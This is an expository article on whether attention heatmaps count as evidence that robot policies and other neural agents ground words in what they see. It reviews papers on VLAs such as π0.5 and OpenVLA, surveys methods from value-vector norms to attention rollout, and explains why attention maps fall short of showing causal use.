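# Attention Maps as Evidence of Grounding in Neural Agents

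## Attention maps, agents and three claims about grounding

An attention map shows how strongly a neural network weights each part of an image while it computes an answer or an action. It is usually a heatmap laid over the image, bright where the weights are high and dark where they are low. Researchers who build neural agents, which are networks that choose actions in a real or simulated environment, publish these maps as evidence of how the agents work. A typical example has a table with groceries on it, the instruction "pick up the butter", and a bright spot on the butter. Even if the agent has located the butter, it does not follow that its arm moves there for that reason, though readers will naturally conclude both.

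"Grounding" has several uses in philosophy and computer science. Here it means the ability to connect a word to its referent (the object the word picks out) in the scene currently in front of the camera. The definition specifies the current scene because a robot can also reach the butter by going to the spot where butter has always been.

People have read attention in this way almost from the start. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) recalls that early machine translation work displayed which source words the network weighted while producing each translated word, and that the pairs were often translations of each other. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind the agents discussed here, and mentioned more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of attention.

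### How attention weights become a heatmap

A transformer works on tokens, each represented by a long list of numbers. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. An image is cut into small squares, called patches, and an encoder turns each patch into one image token. The tokens from the instruction and the camera image then form a single sequence, and attention is the step that passes information between tokens.

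For every token, an attention layer computes three vectors by multiplying the token with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how well the two match. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The token that supplied the query then receives the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For a query *q*, keys *k* and vectors of length *d*, the weight on token *j* is

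$$w_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

or softmax(*qk*/√*d*) for short.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Let the vectors have length 4, so that √*d* is 2, and let the token "butter" have the query (2, 0, 2, 0). Three patches show the butter, a basket and the bare table, with keys (2, 1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 0, 2). The dot products are 6, 2 and 0, and halving them gives 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these numbers are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the weights come out at 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The token "butter" therefore takes in mostly the value vector of the butter patch. (In a real network it would also spread some of its weight over the other words.)

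Dividing by √*d* keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of the query and the key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*, so scores tend to grow with the number of components. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where the network hardly learns. In the example, the weight on the butter patch would be 0.98 without the division, instead of 0.84.

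A heatmap shows the weights but not the values. This matters because some tokens, known as attention sinks, receive high weights regardless of the question but contribute little content.

Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices and so produces its own attention weights. The layers are stacked, each working on the output of the one before, which multiplies the number of possible maps. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines attention in π0.5, a robot-control network that has 18 layers of 8 heads and receives 256 patches from each camera. One word token therefore has 144 attention weights on every patch, or 36,864 for a single camera image. In OpenVLA-OFT, another network in the study, 32 layers of 32 heads bring the total to 262,144.

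The printed map shows 256 numbers, one for each patch in a 16-by-16 grid laid over the photograph. To get each number, Zhang and colleagues average the attention weights over all layers and heads. π0.5 has ten tokens that produce the movement and computes each set of movements in ten steps, so for these tokens they average over the tokens and steps too, and each number on the map is the average of 14,400 weights. A map made from a single layer or head may look quite different, even for the same network at the same moment.

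The colour scale matters too. If it runs from the lowest to the highest value in each picture, even nearly uniform attention will produce a bright spot somewhere. Numerical measures are safer. Zhang and colleagues mostly divide the attention on an object's patches by the average over the whole image, so that 1 means no preference. Others report attention mass, the fraction of all image attention that falls inside a region. These two measures can leave very different impressions. For example, an object that covers 8 of the 256 patches and receives five times the image average has an attention mass of only 16%.

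A bright patch in a heatmap may also reflect more than the part of the image it covers. Bastings and Filippova note that attention weights describe one point in the computation, and by then each token may already contain information from other inputs. In a middle layer, the token at the butter's position may hold information about the basket or the instruction as well as the butter, but its weight still appears on the image patch where the token began.

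### Robot policies that take images and instructions

Much of the recent work on attention in agents concerns vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the usual training objective, which is to maximise the probability of the recorded movement given the images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction. The network can use any cue that predicts the recorded movement, so this objective doesn't require it to find an object named in the instruction, such as butter, by looking for it.

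OpenVLA is the simpler of the two systems that matter most here. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) built it with 7 billion parameters and trained it on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. It takes a 224 by 224 pixel image and an instruction, and produces seven numbers that control the arm. The range of each number is divided into 256 bins, each with its own token, so the network generates a movement much as a language model generates a sentence. The sequence consists of the image patches, then the instruction, then the action tokens, and each token can attend only to those before it. A later variant, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs continuous numbers.

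π0.5, built by the company Physical Intelligence, differs in ways that matter for reading its attention. Image and instruction tokens attend to each other in both directions, so an image patch can take in information from the word "butter", and the word can take in information from the patch. A separate, smaller set of weights, the action expert, refines random noise into a short sequence of movements over ten steps. The training data were also much more varied. Black and colleagues combined about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in some 100 homes with data from other robots and with web data, including examples in which the network had to locate objects in images. Robots running the trained model cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Physical Intelligence has since published newer models, but the weights of π0.5 and OpenVLA are public, so outsiders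 can examine how these models work internally.

They mostly do so in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Three of its suites have ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but the bowl's location varies. In LIBERO-Object, it picks up a different item in each task, as in "pick up the butter and place it in the basket". LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and layout the same but changes what the robot should do with them. The fourth suite has 100 tasks that are more varied, and researchers often test on ten long ones from it.

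In its original form, LIBERO-Object is a weak test of grounding because an object's name predicts its position. *SemanticVLA* (2025), which presents another robot policy, describes the suite as a test of semantic understanding in which object positions stay constant. According to Zhang and colleagues, each task puts its requested object at one of two fixed positions, so a policy could do well by learning which position goes with each of ten names. π0.5 succeeds in 98% of 50 episodes of the unaltered butter task, but one would expect that result whether the policy locates the butter by sight or has memorized its position.

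### Name attention and action attention

The phrase "the model attends to the butter" is ambiguous because attention runs from one token to another, and the phrase doesn't specify which tokens it runs from. Name attention runs from the tokens that name the object to the image patches, and action attention from the tokens that produce the movement to the same patches. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) maps both kinds for π0.5 and OpenVLA. It interprets action attention as showing which regions the policy uses when it generates movements, and name attention as showing how the words of the instruction connect to the image while the network builds its internal representation.

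When the token "butter" puts a high weight on an image patch, information passes from the patch to the word token. This affects the arm only if the action tokens then draw information from that word token, or from other tokens that have attended to it. High attention from the action tokens to the butter patches is more directly connected to the movement, but it is still ambiguous, because the action tokens may get the angle at which to close the gripper from those patches and the destination from somewhere else. In both systems the action tokens can also attend directly to the instruction, so the word "butter" can influence the movement without any information from the image.

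Name attention and action attention maps can differ at the same moment. In π0.5, Zhang and colleagues found that name attention on the requested object stayed high in the main camera even when the object was far from the gripper, while action attention on it fell with distance. Readers therefore need to know which kind of attention a map shows, and a caption that mentions only "attention" leaves this out.

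### Localisation, tracking and causal use

Authors use heatmaps to support at least three claims, which need different evidence.

Localisation is the claim that attention falls on the referent. If the instruction is "pick up the butter", the bright patches show the butter. A single map can support this claim for the scenes examined, but a number computed from many maps is better evidence.

Tracking is the claim that attention moves with the referent. If someone slides the butter to the other side of the table, the bright region of the map should follow it, and if the instruction changes to "pick up the milk", the bright region should move to the milk. Testing this requires comparing maps, because a single map, however sharp, could come from a network that attends to that part of the table in every scene, or to any small yellow box regardless of the instruction.

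Causal use is the claim that the action depends on the information taken from the referent. If the network had extracted different information from the butter's patches, the arm would have gone somewhere else. Attention maps can't show this, however many are collected, because the claim is about the movement.

Localisation can easily be true while causal use is false. Suppose that a policy has kept from its web training the ability to connect the word "butter" with pictures of butter, so its name attention lands on the right patches. Suppose also that the butter stood at the back left of the table in every robot recording, and that the action tokens have learned to map the word directly to that place. If the policy is tested with the butter at the back left, the heatmap will highlight the butter and the gripper will close on it, but the arm would make the same movement if the network received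 no information from the butter's patches. The resulting figure would look just like one from a policy that does find the butter by sight, and only moving the butter would reveal the difference. Something close to this happens in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that name attention in π0.5 followed a moved object while the arm mostly went back to the old place, although the visual information did have some influence on the movement.

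The movement can also depend on attention that barely shows in the averaged map. For example, one head out of 144 in π0.5 could put all its image attention on the butter while the other 143 spread theirs evenly, and the movement could depend entirely on that one head. If the butter covers 8 patches, the averaged map gives it about 1.2 times the image average, which is too small a difference to notice in a heatmap. Whether a map is bright or dull, it is therefore only weak evidence about causal use.

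What a policy sees can also causally affect where a movement goes, how it is carried out, or both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that visual feedback near the gripper may refine a movement without redirecting it. The butter's patches could then affect the last two centimetres of the grasp but not which side of the table the arm moves to. A claim that the policy "uses" the butter's location should specify which part of the movement it affects.

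### Plausible maps and faithful maps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The butter heatmap is plausible because a person who wanted the butter would look at the butter. It is faithful only if it reflects how the network chose its action. A map that highlighted an empty corner of the table would look wrong, but it might be more faithful if the policy uses that corner to choose its actions.

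Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with an invented system that highlights words in a text as reasons for its answers. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users make better decisions because the sensible-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached them. A heatmap that looks good when a robot succeeds and messy when it fails could be useful in the same way without showing why the robot succeeded or failed.

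Their argument raises a problem for much of the evidence on grounding. They say people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also warn against scoring explanations with human-supplied labels, because these express what the model ought to do. An outline of the butter used to score a heatmap is such a label, even when the simulator draws it. High overlap between the heatmap and the outline supports localisation and makes the heatmap plausible, but it does not show that the heatmap is faithful.

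Every explanation simplifies, so a strict test of faithfulness will always turn up a counterexample. Rather than give up on heatmaps, Jacovi and Goldberg ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. That question is still hard to answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, notes that researchers can measure faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models.

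The most direct proxy for causal use is an intervention. The experimenter changes one thing in the scene or inside the network, such as the link between the action tokens and the butter's patches, keeps the rest as constant as possible, and records whether the movement changes. This can show more than observation because the butter's appearance, name and usual place all lead to the same movement in an ordinary LIBERO scene, so the experimenter has to change one of them to find out which the movement depends on.

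## Attention maps presented as evidence in published agents

Researchers have used heatmaps to support claims about grounding in agents since at least 2017. The early papers also presented other evidence, most of it stronger than the heatmaps.

### Language-learning agents in 2017 and 2018

*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) describes an agent in a simulated 3D room with two objects in front of it. The agent received a single word, such as "pencil" or "blue", and earned a reward for bumping into the object that matched. It learned 56 words: 40 for shapes, 10 for colours and six for patterns, shades and the directions left and right.

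To see how the agent processed these words, Hill and colleagues added attention to its three-layer visual system. The modified network scored how well the word matched each location in each layer, then put all the scores through one softmax, so the weights showed how attention was divided between layers as well as locations. On average over 100 episodes, the network drew more on the lower layers for colour and shade words, and more on the higher layers for shape words. It drew less on vision for direction words than for the others, and the researchers concluded that the agent grounds direction words more in action. They also projected the weights onto the camera image to show where the attention went.

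The averages are better evidence than the pictures, because they compare classes of words and could have shown the opposite. The agent's behaviour is stronger evidence still. The simulator chose the second object and the colours at random, so an agent that ignored the image would have found the right shape at most about half the time, but the trained agent found it reliably.

In another test, the researchers trained agents on a nonsense word, "dax", that always referred to a black pencil. Nothing else in training was black, and there were no other pencils. They then offered each agent a pencil of another colour and a black object of another shape. An agent that had learned eight shape words and eight colour words tended to choose the black object, while one that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words tended to choose the pencil. A heatmap from training could have highlighted the black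 pencil for both agents, even though they had learned different meanings for "dax".

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2018), in *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World*, gave the attention map a larger role, because a command could influence their agent's movement only through the map. The agent moved around a 7 by 7 grid, following commands such as "Please go to the apple". The network built the map in three steps, each time selecting a word and scoring every location by the dot product of the word's vector with the image features there. It could also use one map to shift another. If the destination was the square northwest of the apple, the map for "northwest" moved the bright spot from the apple to that square, so the final map marked the destination even when it was not the named object.

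Yu and colleagues printed six worked examples, each showing the selected words and the attention map at each step, and concluded that the words could pick out referents in the environment. They warned that some intermediate maps were "bogus" and contributed nothing to the final one.

The paper's main evidence was a test with unfamiliar commands. During training, half of the object words never appeared in commands or questions, so the agent met them only as answers to questions. It then reached the right place in 85.2% of the commands containing those words, compared with 90.5% when training had covered the whole vocabulary. The layout also changed between sessions, so the agent couldn't have memorised where things were.

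In the same experiments, Yu and colleagues compared their agent with a version that computed its attention map differently. This version generally did badly with unfamiliar words, but much less so when told to go to the square between two objects. They found that it "learns to cheat" by searching for the visual pattern of a pair of objects, without having to recognise either one. Its map could mark the right square, and the agent could use the map to get there, even if the network had never connected the word "apple" with the apple.

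Sinha, B and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Based Natural Language Grounding by Navigating Virtual Environment*, removed every other source of visual information. Their network turned the instruction into five vectors and compared each with the image features at every location, which produced five maps. It then discarded the image features and gave only the maps to the part that chose the movement. (They describe no softmax, so these maps seem to hold raw match scores rather than shares that add up to 1.)

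For the instruction "Go to small red car", they showed three of the five maps from a 2D grid world. They wrote that one seemed to highlight possible targets and the other two appeared to focus on objects that were not the target. For "Go to tall green torch", they showed two maps beside the agent's view of a 3D environment but did not interpret the maps. They concluded from these pictures that the maps "contain enough information" for the agent to find the best policy.

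That conclusion is probably right, but the evidence for it is the agent's performance rather than the appearance of the maps. The agent reached its target in 92% of 100 test episodes in the grid world, and the maps were its only visual input, so they must have contained enough information. This would hold even if they had looked like noise. Sinha and colleagues also compared their design with two other ways of combining words and images. In the hardest 3D setting, with new combinations of familiar attributes and objects, their agent succeeded 83% of the time and the others 73% and 12%.

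### Two robot policies from 2026

Recent papers show similar pictures for much larger networks but differ in how much they conclude from them. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA using a second network that predicts the consequences of the robot's movements. The second network learned from both failed and successful attempts, and the robot doesn't need it after training. The resulting policy averaged 98.4% on LIBERO.

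Liu and colleagues present heatmaps of action attention. They report that the bright spot consistently lands on the object the robot is handling, and say this demonstrates that attention "grounds decision-making" in the relevant regions. In an appendix with maps from two other simulated benchmarks, they add that the policy has "strong immunity to visual distractor noise" and that the maps explain why it generalises well. These claims are about which parts of the image causally affect the policy's actions, and the maps can't support them.

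Liu and colleagues colour only the top 3% to 10% of the attention mass. If that figure is literal, at least 90% of the attention falls on uncoloured parts of the image, so a reader can't tell from the picture whether the background receives little. They also present the maps as showing how their training method changes the policy's internal representation, but they include no maps from a policy trained without it. If that policy's attention also landed on the object, attention could hardly explain the improvement.

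Their benchmark results are more convincing. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, the success rate with random clutter, lighting and backgrounds rose from 80.2% for the base policy to 86.1% with the full method. This is good evidence that the training helps and that the policy copes with distractions, but it doesn't show whether attention plays any part in either.

*SLIM-0.5B* (2026) presents its attention maps more cautiously, as a qualitative diagnostic and not as causal attributions. The paper introduces SLIM, a small robot policy that first learns how movements and changes in the camera image predict each other, and only then learns to perform tasks. It compares SLIM's heatmaps with those of a policy that skipped the first stage, at three moments in each of two sequences. SLIM's attention followed the object, the gripper and the area where they meet more consistently, while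 the other policy's attention was more diffuse and fell more often on the robot's body or unrelated parts of the scene.

It also names the layer, the fifteenth of 16, and explains how the maps combine the action tokens. Each patch gets the highest weight that any action token gives it, so a single token can make a patch look bright. With these details and a comparison policy, *SLIM-0.5B* gives readers much more to check than *WorldGuide* does. Yet it then says that the maps and the benchmark results together indicate a shift in the visual evidence "used by the action stream", and "used" implies the causal claim that the disclaimer had ruled out.

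Counting the gripper as a relevant region also creates a problem. As the gripper approaches the object, a map that follows the gripper becomes indistinguishable from one that follows the object. Only the early frames, when the two are far apart, can show which one the attention follows.

### What a map shows in different network designs

How much an attention map reveals depends on what else in the network can influence the action. In the agent that Sinha and colleagues built, the image can affect the action only through five attention maps, so the architecture alone establishes that any response to the image passes through them. But this doesn't show which maps, or which values in them, affect the action. The action could depend on a faint pattern in a corner rather than the bright spot on the torch.

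The grid-world agent of Yu and colleagues chooses its movements using an attention map, computed from the instruction and the image, and a terrain map of walls and objects, computed from the image alone. So in a given scene, a new command can change the movement only by changing the attention map. This makes the attention map unusually informative about the effect of the words, although the version that cheated shows that the map can be right for the wrong reason.

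In other designs the attention map is itself the output. *GUI-Actor* (2025) describes an agent from Microsoft and two universities that operates computer programs by looking at screenshots. Most such agents write the position of a click as text, for example "x=0.125, y=0.23". This one compares a special token with every patch of the screenshot, and the resulting attention weights select the place to click. The training data mark the correct button or menu item with a box, and the network learns to put its attention there by minimising

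$$L = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{a_i}$$

where *a* is the attention weight on patch *i*, and *p* is an equal share for each patch that the box touches and zero for the others. If a button covers four patches, each has a *p* of 0.25. A map that spreads all its weight evenly over them has a loss of 0, and one that puts only half its weight there, again evenly, has a loss of about 0.69.

Such a map shows where the agent is going to click, which is more than any map from a robot policy can show, but the agent may click in the wrong place. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution screenshots from professional software, the better of two versions clicked inside the correct box 44.6% of the time, so more than half the time the map showed a click in the wrong place. The map also doesn't show why a patch scored highly. The network may have read the label on a button, or learned that buttons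 of this kind are usually in the top right corner.

*GUI-Actor* also has an optional second network that checks the choice of where to click. It goes through up to 20 candidate locations in order of attention weight and accepts the first one it rates as likely enough to fit the instruction. With this check, the agent may not click the patch with the highest attention weight, because the map only supplies the candidates and their order.

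VLAs are a third kind of design, in which attention from the action tokens to the image is one of many routes by which information reaches the action. In SLIM, for example, the action tokens can also draw on a token that encodes the state of the robot's arm, and they receive the instruction through a separate attention step. A map from one layer of such a network shows where some of the visual information came from, but not how much the movement depends on it.

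The word-learning agent falls between these designs. In the modified version, all visual information passed through the attention weights, but the word also reached the rest of the network directly. The agent could therefore have learned to go left on the word "left" with little help from the image. That would fit the finding that the agent relied less on vision for direction words. A heatmap for "left" would then be weak evidence of how the agent chose its path.

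### Chosen examples, layers and heads

Even where the design makes a map informative, researchers still choose which maps to print. *SLIM-0.5B* calls its two sequences representative, but readers cannot check this. If attention landed on the right object in only 3 scenes out of 10, a researcher who looked at 20 scenes would still find about six good examples, enough to fill a figure. Measuring the overlap between map and object in every test scene avoids this problem.

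The choice of layer and head matters at least as much. Ilinykh and Dobnik (2022), in *Attention as Grounding*, measured its effect in a transformer that writes descriptions of rooms. The network isn't an agent, but it connects words with objects in a similar way. It has six layers of eight heads and receives 36 detected objects for each image. For each noun phrase, such as "a pink couch", they calculated how much of the attention on objects went to the matching one. The average was 16% in the first layer and up to 29% in deeper layers, and the best single head reached 33%. Attention spread evenly would give each object just under 3%, so the network does connect nouns with objects. But a figure made from the best head would show about twice as much attention on the couch as one made from the first layer. Even the best head gives two thirds of its attention to other objects.

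These percentages are only a rough guide. Ilinykh and Dobnik matched phrases to objects automatically, and the method was right only 44% of the time on the ten images they checked by hand. They also gave the network human-written descriptions instead of letting it produce its own.

If a model has enough attention heads, some will produce convincing maps by chance. Suppose that the brightest patch for each of the 144 heads in π0.5 fell in a random place, and that the butter covered 8 of the 256 patches. Each head would have a 1 in 32 chance of hitting the butter, so four or five would hit it on average. A researcher who searched for a head that "finds the butter" would almost certainly succeed, even though the heads' brightest patches had nothing to do with the butter.

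A deeper weakness is that these papers don't specify what kind of map would count against their claims. Sinha and colleagues interpreted highlights on the target as showing possible destinations, and highlights on other objects as part of what the agent combines to reach the target while avoiding the rest. Both readings are reasonable, since an agent has to know what to avoid, but together they can explain a bright spot on almost any object. The regions Liu and colleagues count as relevant include the gripper, the object, its handle, the place where it should go and both robot arms, which leaves little besides the table and the wall in a picture of a robot at work. Atrey and colleagues reviewed the use of saliency maps (heatmaps of what matters to a network) for reinforcement learning agents and similarly found that the explanations were often unfalsifiable.

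Researchers can avoid fitting an interpretation to an attention map after the fact by committing to a prediction before they look. For example, they could specify a layer and an averaging method, then predict that the brightest patch will fall on the butter in at least 80 of 100 scenes and move to the milk when the instruction changes. A map that highlighted the wrong object would then count as a failure, whereas at present researchers can look for another interpretation.

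### Whether heatmaps help people judge a model

Even if a heatmap proves little about how a network works, it could help people judge when to rely on the network. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) tested this with 180 people from a university's psychology participant pool, none with a background in computer vision or deep learning. The participants saw images of birds and a neural network's identifications of them. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups. Five groups also saw heatmaps, each group's made by a different method, and three saw other kinds of explanation, such as how the picture would have to change for the network to give a different answer. The last group saw no explanation.

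The participants then predicted when the network would be right and when it would be wrong. Akula and Zhu scored the two separately, as the percentage of the network's correct answers that a person expected to be correct, and the percentage of its errors that the person expected to be errors. Their measure of reliance combines the two scores, so a person who trusts the network blindly gets no credit for spotting errors. The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations on any of these measures, while two of the other kinds of explanation did significantly better than the heatmaps. Participants also rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the alternatives. In a further test with three networks of differing reliability, heatmaps were no better than no explanation at helping people tell which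 networks were more reliable.

The title overstates what the study found. Each group had about 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. More importantly, all five methods estimate which parts of an image matter to the answer without displaying attention weights, for instance by hiding parts of the image or calculating how sensitive the answer is to each pixel. The network that identified the birds was also not a transformer. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that heatmaps in general help untrained people predict a network's mistakes, but the study didn't test whether an attention map would help an engineer foresee that a robot is about to pick up the wrong object.

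## What an attention weight measures inside the model

An attention weight is only one of the factors that determine what a patch contributes to a transformer's output, and the heatmap does not show the others. The brightest patch is therefore not necessarily the most important one, though readers naturally take it to be.

### Weights and value vectors

After adding up the weighted value vectors, an attention head passes the sum through one more learned matrix. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that one can apply this matrix to each value vector first and get the same answer:

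$$y = \sum_j w_j\, f(x_j)$$

Token *j* enters the layer as the vector *x*, which the layer's matrices turn into the value vector *f*(*x*). The token contributes *w f*(*x*), where *w* is its attention weight, so a high weight on a very short value vector adds almost nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the length, or norm, of *w f*(*x*).

Suppose that the action token divides its attention between three regions of the image as follows:

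| Region | Weight | Length of transformed value vector | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butter | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 68% |
| Gripper | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 27% |
| Background | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 5% |

About two thirds of what the action token takes in comes from the butter, but the heatmap peaks on the background, so a reader would conclude that the policy had missed the butter.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, gives very high weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the token contributes little because its vectors are short. Across the heads, the higher the weight on a separator, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Weights may therefore be a tolerable guide to how much ordinary tokens contribute, but a very bad one for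 a few special tokens.

They also used a German-to-English translation network to test whether norms match words better than weights do. Judged against word pairs that people had matched by hand, the weights in the best layer had an error score of 29.8, where 0 is perfect, and the norms had 25.0. This improvement is modest, and the choice of layer mattered much more, since the scores averaged over all layers were 68.5 and 60.4. Because people supplied the correct pairs, this test also measures whether norms are plausible rather than whether they are faithful.

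Norms can also mislead, because the network adds vectors, not their lengths. If the butter's contribution of 1.0 and the gripper's 0.4 point in roughly opposite directions, their sum has a length of only about 0.6. Two patches with long, exactly opposite contributions would have the largest shares in the table and no joint effect. Kobayashi and colleagues add up each token's contributions from all heads before measuring the length, which accounts for cancellation between heads but not between tokens. Length also doesn't determine effect, since later layers may respond strongly to a short vector in one direction and hardly at all to a long one in another.

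### Mixing across layers

The table also assumes that the butter's token contains information about the butter. That is fair at the start of the network but less so in later layers, because every attention step adds information from other tokens.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT. They calculated how sensitive each token's vector was to small changes in each input word, as a share of its total sensitivity to all the input words. The word at the token's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, about 30% of tokens were more sensitive to some other word than to their own.

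But Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover the original word from the token's vector, and in the last layer it still picked the right word from the sentence 93% of the time. So a token can keep its identity even when most of its content comes from other tokens. If the same holds for images, a late-layer token at the butter's position probably still contains some information about the butter, but the action token may be using other information in it.

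In a vision-language model, image patches also exchange information inside the vision encoder, before the language model receives them. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested how well a linear classifier could tell a token's place in the image grid from its vector. The classifier succeeded in the encoder's early layers but largely failed by the final ones. Inside the language model, position became readable again, most clearly around layer 12 of LLaVA-7B and layer 7 of InternVL3.5-8B. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) also found that the language model's layers retain information about the image's layout. These results are somewhat reassuring about heatmaps, but a token that encodes its own position accurately can still carry content from other parts of the image.

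*To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) describes certain tokens in the vision encoder that collect information from wide areas of the image. When the researchers decoded these tokens into words, the words named the main object, such as "cat" or "person". A bright spot on an empty part of the table could therefore mark a token that carries information about the butter.

Information also moves from the image tokens to the text tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the vectors of all the image tokens, one layer at a time, and recorded whether the answer changed. After the intermediate layers, replacing them no longer changed the answer, because the visual information had already reached the text tokens. A heatmap from a later layer could therefore show a sharp spot on an object even though the image tokens no longer affect the answer.

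In π0.5, but not in OpenVLA, image tokens also attend to text tokens, so even the token for a patch showing the basket can take in information from the word "butter". *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that mixing with text often makes image tokens lose their direct correspondence to their original image regions, and proposes a training method to prevent this.

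### Residual connections and feed-forward layers

Attention accounts for only part of what happens in each layer. If *x* is a token's vector when it enters a layer, the layer computes

$$\hat{x} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x' = \hat{x} + \text{FFN}(\hat{x})$$

and passes on *x*′. The *x* and *x̂* that the layer carries over unchanged are the residual connections. FFN is the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

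Because of the residual connection, a token keeps the information it gathered in earlier layers. An action token could take the butter's position from the image in layer 5 and carry it to the end, while its attention in layer 12 falls on the gripper. The layer 12 map would be accurate but would omit the information that sends the arm to the butter. An attention map also doesn't show how much attention changes the token's vector. If that vector has a length of 20 and attention adds a vector of length 1, the whole heatmap describes a change of about 5%.

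The feed-forward network can then transform the information attention has brought in. It could suppress the butter's position, amplify it, or combine it with the instruction to produce something close to a direction of movement. The network processes each token separately, so these changes don't appear in that layer's attention weights.

π0.5 has a further step that the map omits. As Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, explain, its action expert multiplies the result of attention by a gate, a set of numbers that depends on how far the network has got in refining noise into a movement. The same attention map can therefore have different effects at the first and last of the ten steps.

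Bastings and Filippova recommend saliency methods for these reasons. These methods estimate how much each part of the input affects the output through the whole network, including the residual connections and feed-forward layers. One simple version takes the gradient of the output with respect to each input vector and multiplies it by that vector, which requires only one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable and that a single score per input cannot fully explain what a deep network does.

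### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct for mixing using the attention weights alone. Their method, attention rollout, traces the weights back through the layers to the original input. It assumes that half of each token's content comes through the residual connection and half through attention. If *A* is the table of a layer's attention weights, averaged over heads, and *I* is the identity matrix, the method computes

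$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,A_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2\,\hat{A}_1$$

and each row of *R* gives one token's estimated shares of the original inputs.

An example network has two layers and three tokens: a butter patch, a table patch and an action token. In the first layer, the table patch puts all its weight on the butter patch, and the other two tokens attend only to themselves. After the residual correction, the table patch contains half butter and half table. In the second layer, the action token puts 0.1 of its weight on the butter patch and 0.9 on the table patch. The correction halves these to 0.05 and 0.45, and the other 0.5 stays with the action token. Its share of butter is then 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.275, and its share of table is 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. In the ordinary map of the second layer, the table is nine times brighter than the butter, but rollout gives the butter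 a slightly larger share.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. For a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets", the network has to rely on "key". They blanked out each word in turn, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared the result with attention. In the last of six layers, the rank correlation averaged 0.29 for the raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. For a network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, they compared attention with gradients instead, and the correlations in the last layer were only 0.09 for the raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

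Rollout has most of the problems described above. It leaves out value vectors and feed-forward networks, so it would assign the butter 0.275 even if the table patch had taken in nothing useful from it. It also assumes the equal split between attention and the residual connection rather than measuring it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "information flow" to mean only the flow that rollout estimates, not the exact evolution of the network's vectors.

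The map that rollout produces also doesn't depend on which output one wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that, for image classifiers, rollout gives the same map for every possible class. For an action token that encodes both the arm's direction and the closing of the gripper, rollout would give the same map for both.

Rollout has another difficulty in networks such as OpenVLA, where tokens attend only to earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warned that it would favour the start of the sequence there, because more tokens can attend to the early ones. *AtMan* (2023) tried an adapted version on a text-generating model with image input and found large artefacts at the last two image patches. Rollout located objects with an average precision of 43.6, compared with 65.5 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention and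 records the effect on the output.

### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output often does not determine its attention weights, because many different heatmaps can produce exactly the same output for the same input.

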